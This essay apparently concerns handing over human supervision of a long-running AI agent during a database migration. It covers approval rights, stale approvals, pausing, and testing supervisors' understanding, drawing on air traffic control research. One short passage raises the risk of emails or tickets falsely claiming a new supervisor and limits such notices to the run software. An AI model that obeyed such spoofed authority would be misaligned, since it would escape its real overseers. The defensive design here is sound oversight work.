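At GitLab, engineers start writing their notes 30 minutes before the shift ends. If an incident is still open, they must tell the next engineer immediately, stay to explain what they have tried and where they are stuck, and recommend what to do next. GitLab prefers a live conversation of 15 to 20 minutes, in which the outgoing engineer checks that the next one has understood. The next engineer then confirms receiving the information. The outgoing engineer is now officially off duty and doesn't have to rejoin the work, but stays near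 a laptop for another 30 minutes to answer questions.

This arrangement keeps knowledge available after authority has moved, which would suit supervisors of agents as well. But the acknowledgment concerns information, and GitLab's advice for engineers who "inherit a shift with no context" implies that responsibility can also pass at the scheduled time, so an engineer could be on call without having accepted the incident. The air traffic rule is safer for an agent that can change a customer database, because authority stays with the outgoing supervisor until the next one takes it.

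Other people also need to know about the change. Shell's *Position Transition Checklist*, written for teams that manage industrial emergencies, has the incoming person update the organization chart, put on the vest for the role, check the communications plan and have the change announced. In the migration, the legal department and the data protection officer need to reach whoever is on duty. One shared phone number or address for the role would save them from keeping track of the shifts.

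### One named holder of approval rights

For each run, the software should store the name of the one person who can approve the agent's actions. When the incoming supervisor presses a button to take over, the software records the time, removes the previous supervisor's approval rights and starts sending requests to the new one. Because the button press both transfers authority and records the transfer, the supervisor doesn't have to remember the time and enter it afterward, as a controller does.

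An old browser window could still cause an overlap. Suppose the outgoing supervisor has a request open at 8:20, authority transfers at 8:21, and they press "approve" at 8:22. Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* describes a solution to the equivalent software problem, in which an old copy of a program may still be running after a new one has replaced it. Each attempt to run the program gets a higher number than the last, and the log rejects entries from any attempt that a newer one has replaced. A company could number its supervisors' periods of authority in the same way. The approval at 8:22 would carry the previous period's number, and the software would reject it.

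During the overlap, either supervisor should be able to pause the run, even though only one holds approval rights, because waiting for the right person could be worse than an unnecessary pause. Only the holder of approval rights should be able to resume it. The pause should normally take effect at the end of the current step, since halting halfway through connecting the invoicing software could itself cause damage. An immediate stop should be available for emergencies.

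If the incoming supervisor never arrives, the outgoing one keeps the rights until a lead accepts them. If the outgoing supervisor loses their connection before the transfer, the lead needs a way to take over without their consent, and the software should restrict the agent until the lead does.

### Requests that arrive during the change

The outgoing supervisor still has the approval rights during the briefing, so they are responsible for any request that arrives then. Because they will soon be unable to watch what follows, it is usually better to hold the request, include it in the briefing and let the incoming supervisor decide. If it cannot wait, the outgoing supervisor should interrupt the briefing to deal with it, then tell the incoming supervisor what they decided.

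A held request can be forgotten. Airbyte's *Agent state machines for business workflows* recommends giving every waiting request a time limit and a destination for when it expires. It cites the purchasing software Coupa, which repeats reminders and can pass an unanswered document to the next approver. In the migration, an unanswered request could go to the lead after 30 minutes. Silence must never count as approval. The request to delete the old records may go only to the data protection officer.

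The agent may also repeat a request if it gets no answer. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026) recommends giving each operation an identifier so that other systems can recognize a repeated call. If both copies of a request have the same identifier, the two supervisors can't answer it separately, and the agent can't carry out the action twice.

### Which approvals outlast the supervisor

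The outgoing supervisor may have approved actions that the agent has not yet taken. It makes more sense to treat different kinds of approval differently than to let them all lapse or all stand at the handover. If they all lapse, the incoming supervisor gets many requests in the first few minutes and may approve them without reading them. If they all stand, the incoming supervisor becomes responsible for decisions they have never seen.

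| Decision before the handover | After the handover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one specific action | Stands if the incoming supervisor confirms it and its conditions still hold | Copy the three small tables after comparing orders. |
| Standing permission for a type of action | Lapses unless the incoming supervisor renews it | Retry failed batches without asking. |
| Refusal | Stands until someone with the authority to change it does so | Do not increase the batch size. |
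| Approval from someone outside the shift | Stands within its stated limits | The data protection officer approves deletion of the old orders table. |

Standing permissions carry the most risk because they may depend on something the outgoing supervisor was doing. Suppose the supervisor let the agent retry failed batches because they were watching the load on the old database. The permission would still be in the record after they went home, but they would no longer be watching the load.

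An approval can also go out of date without any change of supervisor. In the spare-parts example from *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, the supplier may raise the price after the manager has approved it and the agent has placed the order. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* recommends recording an approval as a change of state and rechecking the plan's assumptions before the next change to a live system. The software can do part of this by attaching conditions to each approval, such as which tables it covers and when it expires.

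### What the agent needs to know

The software should tell the agent about the change of supervisor, mainly so that the agent doesn't mistake the new supervisor's first message for a new task. The notice could read: "The day supervisor took over approvals at 8:21. The goal, plan, refusals and blockers have not changed. Standing permissions have lapsed. One request is still waiting for an answer."

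The agent reads tickets and emails, in which anyone could claim to be the new supervisor. It should therefore accept notice of a change of supervisor only from the software that manages the run. Compaction may later remove that notice from the agent's context, so the software has to enforce approval rights itself. Nobody seems to have tested how agents respond to these notices, or whether some wordings lead them to reopen settled questions.

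### Pausing, restricting or continuing the run

While the supervisors talk, the company can pause the agent, limit it to actions it can easily reverse, or let it continue as usual.

| Choice | Advantage | Cost | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The briefing stays accurate and no requests arrive. | The run takes longer, and the old database keeps changing. | The next step is irreversible or the situation is unclear. |
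| Restrict | Safe work continues. | Someone has to decide in advance which actions are reversible. | The agent has enough safe work to do. |
| Continue | No delay, and no extra rules to set up. | The agent may act on a mistake while both people are distracted. | All the agent's work is low-risk. |

Pausing the agent adds little time if the handovers are short. Twenty minutes at each of the five handovers would add 100 minutes to the 72-hour migration, or about 2%. Restate points out that the software must save which approvals the agent was waiting for and how much time remained on its timers, and that a well-designed pause uses no computing resources.

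Long pauses are riskier than short ones. Petkov argues in *Agentic Work Must Be Time-Bound* that the longer a run lasts, the more the outside world and the program's own code change around it. These changes are unlikely to matter much in 20 minutes, but they could during the ten hours between a New York shift and a London one. After such a gap, the agent should check the state of both databases before it changes anything. Petkov would also set strict time limits and restart failed attempts in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation could remove outdated assumptions, but the run would depend more on its state summary and list of blockers.

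Restricting the agent to reversible actions seems the best default for the migration. Copying and comparing tables can fill a 20-minute briefing, so letting the agent continue without limits would save little time. Deciding which actions are reversible is difficult. Correcting a customer's address looks reversible if the software saves the old value, but a letter may go to the wrong house before anyone restores it. As with the deletion rule, the company should enforce the limits through the agent's database permissions.

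### The 8 a.m. handover, minute by minute

The agent has just started comparing the orders table. It could finish early and move on to the addresses, so the software temporarily limits it to reading the databases. This timeline is invented.

| Time | What happens | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The incoming supervisor logs in without approval rights, reads the note and looks at the agent's current work and pending requests. | Outgoing |
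| 8:08 | The briefing begins. | Outgoing |
| 8:12 | The agent asks to use eight connections to the old database instead of two, so that it can finish comparing by nine. The outgoing supervisor holds the request, and the comparison continues at its current speed. | Outgoing |
| 8:13 | The briefing resumes. The outgoing supervisor explains the request and mentions that the old database stalled during the night. | Outgoing |
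| 8:17 | The incoming supervisor reads back the situation, and the outgoing one corrects the mistake about the addresses. | Outgoing |
| 8:19 | The software blocks the transfer because the incoming supervisor's settings automatically approve extra connections. The incoming supervisor changes them to require approval. | Outgoing |
| 8:21 | The incoming supervisor says "I have the migration" and accepts the approval rights. The software records the transfer and informs the agent. | Incoming |
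| 8:23 | The incoming supervisor refuses the eight connections until the database team has found out why the old database stalled. | Incoming |
| 8:24 | The outgoing supervisor reviews the note and notices that it gives the database team's night number. The incoming supervisor replaces it with the day number. | Incoming |
| 8:35 | The outgoing supervisor signs off but can answer questions until 9:05. | Incoming |

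The settings check at 8:19 prevents a small version of the Nogales accident. Without it, the software could have approved the waiting request as soon as authority moved at 8:21, and the extra load might have stalled the old database again. The read-only restriction would not have prevented this, because the additional connections would only have read data.

The read-only restriction stays in force after the outgoing supervisor leaves. The incoming supervisor lifts it once they have checked the list of 40 customers and the sample of addresses. The agent loses no time unless it finishes the comparison before those checks are complete.

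The main cost is paying two supervisors for 35 minutes per handover, or about three hours over all five. A more serious interruption would make this handover longer. If the old database had stalled at 8:12, the outgoing supervisor would have paused the agent, called the database team and kept the approval rights until the situation was clear enough to brief the incoming supervisor again.

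## The first hour after taking over, and how to test the handover

At 8:35 the outgoing supervisor signs off, and the incoming one is alone with the migration. This may be a dangerous time. Parke and Mishkin report that in one study a quarter of American air traffic controllers' operational errors came in the first 15 minutes after a relief briefing, though this figure does not show that handovers cause errors. An operational error usually means that a controller let two aircraft get closer together than the rules allow.

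### Where the quarter comes from

The original study, *The Role of Shiftwork and Fatigue in Air Traffic Control Operational Errors* (Della Rocco, 1999), analyzed 3,222 incidents from 1988 to early 1994. Errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes at a position, and 46% occurred in the first 30. The first 15 minutes therefore account for at least 23%, which is consistent with the figure of a quarter. But the study measured time since the controller began working the position, and controllers can begin without relieving anyone. Deficient relief briefings contributed to only 5.1% of the errors.

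A later study, *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008), found a similar pattern. It cites an analysis in which each of the first three ten-minute periods contained about 15 to 18% of the errors, and its own data from 2001 to 2004 were much the same.

Neither study could account for exposure, the amount of time controllers spend at a position. Every stint has a first 15 minutes, but many end before the second hour. If errors were equally likely at every minute and all stints lasted one hour, 25% of errors (15/60) would fall in the first 15 minutes. If all stints lasted two hours, 12.5% (15/120) would, and an observed share of 25% would be twice that expected by chance.

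The one-hour case is the closer match. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) uses sign-on records that labor agreements had previously kept from researchers. They cover 1,397,206 stints at six American centers in 2006, which lasted 55 minutes on average. Nobody has published such records for Della Rocco's period.

Stints vary in length, so the average is only a rough guide. Bailey also reports how many controllers were still at their positions at each ten-minute mark, and we can estimate the hours worked from those counts.

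| Time at the position | Errors | Estimated hours worked | Errors per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 145 | 606,000 | 24 |
| 30 to 60 minutes | 85 | 388,000 | 22 |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 47 | 161,000 | 29 |
| 90 to 120 minutes | 11 | 45,000 | 24 |

Half of the 290 errors came in the first 30 minutes of a stint, but so did about half of the work. The error rate in the first ten minutes was 23 per 100,000 hours, no higher than later in the stint. That rate is based on only 52 errors, so the true rate could still be up to about 30% higher than in the rest of the stint.

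Bailey found a slightly lower risk in the second ten minutes than in the first. If poor handovers explained the difference, they would account for about 14 of the 52 early errors. But the risk rose again in the third ten minutes, which handovers cannot easily explain.

The records do not include how much traffic each controller was handling, so handovers may still have had an effect. The controllers also follow a strict relief procedure. A misunderstanding could last much longer for an agent's supervisor, who inherits the results of decisions made over several days, than for a controller, whose aircraft soon leave the sector.

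A company that supervises agents has to use its own data to compare the share of errors made early in a shift with the share of the shift that period takes up. The first 15 minutes are only about 3% of an eight-hour shift, so if supervisors made a quarter of their errors then, the length of that period could not explain why there were so many.

### How people work out what has changed

Bailey and colleagues describe an idealized model of how a controller takes over, developed by researchers for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. The incoming controller first recalls what the sector normally looks like, then studies the current traffic and forms ideas about what is happening. They use the briefing to test these ideas and to understand the outgoing controller's plan. They then imagine how the traffic will develop under that plan and look for conflicts that the briefing did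 not mention. They adopt or change the plan only after completing these steps.

In the model, the incoming controller can take a shortcut by relying on a feel for the sector from past experience, without ever working out the colleague's plan. The day operator at Texas City did something similar when he interpreted a falling gauge based on earlier startups.

Experiments show that it is hard to notice what changed during an interruption. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) divides recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering what one was doing, detecting what has changed, and working out what the changes mean. The paper concentrates on the third, which depends on comparing the present with a memory of the past. A new supervisor has no such memory, and one who returns after a night's sleep has one that is 12 hours old.

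The main test of tools for this stage is *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* by St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005). They divided 35 people among five displays and had them watch about 50 simulated aircraft on a map and report important changes, such as a plane turning toward their ship. Each 15-minute session contained about 36 changes, and the screen went blank five times, for 30 seconds or two minutes.

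People with only the map missed as many as 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions, and 30% of those that happened while they were watching. Another group also had CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a table in which the software listed the time, aircraft and nature of each important change. That group missed none and responded 57% faster than the map-only group.

Another group could replay the interrupted period at 20 times normal speed. They took longer to report changes than people with no aid, because they had to watch the replay and still missed much of what happened. Even so, they used the replay about 30 times per session and did not use it less as the experiment went on. A supervisor who scrolls quickly through the log may also feel well informed but miss an important entry.

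A fourth group saw red markers on aircraft that had changed, but the markers didn't show what the change was. This group missed few changes but made the most mistakes, often because they had to guess. A list of changes for supervisors should therefore give the old and new values, such as "batch size reduced from 50,000 rows to 5,000", rather than just "settings changed".

### When a list of changes gets in the way

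Later experiments found that such a table can do harm. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) gave 51 students a similar simulation, but the students also had to classify aircraft and fire missiles at hostile ones. Students with a CHEX table missed 14.9% of critical changes, compared with 13.2% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the students with the table reported a higher mental workload and let more aircraft hit their ship. They looked at the table only about 2% of the time.

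In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect changes. This time, the same table helped them miss fewer changes and respond faster. The table was therefore usable, but people could not use it well while doing several other jobs. It listed every change, and only 8 of the 33 in each four-minute session were critical. A shorter list might have worked better, but Vallières and colleagues did not test one.

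*Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 62 students on what happens immediately after an interruption. Students with a change table took 2.6 seconds to resume work after a 24-second break, compared with 2.1 seconds for those without any aid. The interruption affected decisions and eye movements for up to a minute. But the researchers had arranged for no aircraft to become hostile during the break, so the table had little of importance to show.

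These experiments used short interruptions and mostly inexperienced participants, so their times and percentages don't apply to supervisors returning after 12 hours. But they suggest that a supervisor should read a list of changes before accepting approval rights, while the outgoing colleague is still answering requests. In the migration, the incoming supervisor would read it between 8:00 and 8:08.

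The list should contain only changes that could affect a decision. For someone who last worked on the migration 12 hours earlier, it might include the smaller batches, the manual restart of the old database, the 212 mismatched addresses and the legal department's request. The eight finished tables can stay in the state summary.

### What the incoming supervisor should do first

The incoming supervisor looked at the live run at 8:00, but the agent kept working during the briefing, so they should look again after taking over and before relying on the note. They need to check the agent's current action, its latest results, any waiting requests, and the restrictions the software is enforcing. If the note describes a comparison of the orders table but the agent is reading customer records, either the note is out of date or the agent has departed from its plan.

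Next, they should look ahead, as the Eurocontrol model recommends, for actions the company could not easily undo. In the migration, these are the address corrections due at about ten, so they should check the 40 customers and the sample of addresses before doing routine work.

They should finish those checks while the outgoing supervisor can still answer questions. According to Bailey and colleagues, outgoing controllers usually watch their successors for less than 30 seconds. EUROCONTROL's *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises them to stay available for a few minutes, especially when traffic is changing quickly. The outgoing supervisor of the migration can answer questions until 9:05, but the riskiest step starts almost an hour later. If the incoming supervisor reads the 20 addresses at 9:30 and finds a strange one, the person who first suspected a problem may already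 be asleep.

During the first hour, the incoming supervisor should approve actions one at a time and give the agent no new standing permissions. If the supervisor mistakenly gives the agent permission to retry every failed batch, the mistake can cause trouble all day instead of affecting a single batch. The reason for this advice is that waiting does little harm; the controllers' error rates don't show that the first hour is especially dangerous. An hour is a rough guide, and it is better to wait until the supervisor can explain why the agent didn't already have the permission.

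### Testing whether the incoming supervisor understands the run

Companies often check only that information has reached the next person. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) examines three customer service products that transfer a conversation from an AI agent to a person: Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom Fin and Salesforce Agentforce. All three can pass on the conversation or a summary of it. None of the documentation examined in the paper describes a test of whether the person has understood it, although companies using the products could add one.

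Zhu and colleagues propose a "tested handover", in which the people taking over must explain the limits of the work, apply what they have learned, find the right expert and identify unresolved questions. The team then records any gaps and fills them. The researchers illustrate this with hypothetical cases and have not measured its effects. They also warn that a successful read-back does not prove full understanding, and that records of individual performance can become intrusive.

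*Probe questions* are the most direct test. A tester asks the incoming supervisor about the previous shift, as researchers did in the refinery experiment. The questions should require the supervisor to use the information, not just repeat it. For example, the tester might ask, "The agent wants to return to batches of 50,000 rows. What would you need to know first?" A good answer would mention the night's unexplained stall. The supervisor may consult the note, as they would at work, but the tester should record how long they take.

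The outgoing supervisor should answer the same questions separately before leaving. If only the outgoing supervisor answers correctly, the information was lost in the handover. If neither can answer, it was lost earlier or nobody ever had it. If they agree but their answer doesn't match the log, the handover has passed on a mistake, as happened with the pipelines at Buncefield. Comparing the supervisors' answers only with each other would miss this kind of mistake.

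*Planted problems* test whether the supervisor acts on the information. Long stretches of the log may look normal to someone who lacks one fact from the night before, so the planted problem should depend on such a fact. For example, the software could show the supervisor a fake request to use batches of 50,000 rows that has no effect if approved. It would then record whether the supervisor refused and how long they took to recognize the problem.

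Average detection times can mislead if they cover only the problems that people found. In St. John and colleagues' experiment, the replay group took an average of 32 seconds to report changes that happened during interruptions, but that average left out the half of the changes they never reported. A company should report the share of problems that supervisors detect within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes, as well as the typical detection time.

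### Looking for handover failures in ordinary records

A company can also plot supervisors' real errors against the time since they took over. To avoid the mistake made with the controllers' data, it should divide the number of errors in each hour of the shift by the total time supervisors worked in that hour. Suppose supervisors on eight-hour shifts make 40 errors in a year, ten of them in the first hour. If errors were equally likely in every hour, the first hour would have five on average, and it would have ten or more only about 2% of the time. Ten would therefore be a good reason to examine the handovers.

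The plot should use the time when the supervisor made each mistake, not when someone discovered it. A new supervisor may find several of the previous shift's errors in the first hour. If the plot used discovery times, those errors would make the start of the shift look dangerous, when finding them shows the benefit of a second look.

*Reversed approvals* are decisions that the incoming supervisor overturns soon after taking over. *Repeated approvals* are decisions that a supervisor has to make again after a colleague has already made them. Both can mean that information was lost. If the day supervisor refuses to let the agent delete eight tables and the evening supervisor allows it, the evening supervisor probably didn't learn of the refusal during the handover.

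The company should separately count reversals that follow new information, such as approval from the data protection officer. It should also not aim for zero reversals, because a supervisor who never overturns a colleague's decision may understand the run very well or may be accepting everything without checking. Reading a few cases each month would help show which is true.

### The missing experiment

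With these measures, researchers could run an experiment that nobody has yet done with human supervisors of agents. In each pair of participants, one person would supervise part of a simulated migration, then hand it over to the other. Researchers would randomly assign half of the pairs to a structured handover, with the written note, the five-step briefing and a read-back. The other pairs would hand over as they normally would. The incoming supervisor would then face a planted fault.

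In the first part of the run, for instance, the outgoing supervisor learns that the billing table has been "copied" but nobody has compared the records. After the handover, the agent asks to connect the invoicing software to that table. The incoming supervisor detects the fault if they refuse because the records haven't been compared. The researchers don't tell the outgoing supervisor that they will test this fact, because the supervisor would then take special care to mention it.

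To calculate how many handovers the experiment needs, suppose that supervisors detect 80% of the faults after a structured handover and 60% after an ordinary one. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Therefore

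*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 = 78.4

The experiment needs about 80 handovers in each group, or 160 in total. That number depends heavily on how large an effect the researchers want to detect.

| Detection after structured handover | Detection after ordinary handover | Handovers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 80% | 50% | about 36 |

If each handover takes the outgoing supervisor two hours and the incoming one an hour and a half, 160 handovers would take 560 hours of work, which several companies could share.

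The calculation assumes that each handover is independent. If the same people take part repeatedly, a careful supervisor will tend to do well every time, so each additional handover by the same person provides less information. With four handovers per incoming supervisor and a modest correlation of 0.2 between the results of those four, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. Each group would then need about 126 handovers, from 32 incoming supervisors.

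Both groups should have the same amount of time. Otherwise a longer conversation could explain the result, and a company could get the same benefit without the structure. Some runs should contain no fault, because a supervisor who refuses every request would catch every fault but make the agent useless. The researchers would need to add these runs to the 160 and compare the groups' false alarms.

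They could also plant a second kind of fault that anyone can see in the live run, such as a failed comparison. If a structured handover improves detection only of faults that require information from the previous shift, it probably works by passing on knowledge. If it improves detection of both kinds equally, it may simply make people more alert, and a company could look for a quicker way to do that.
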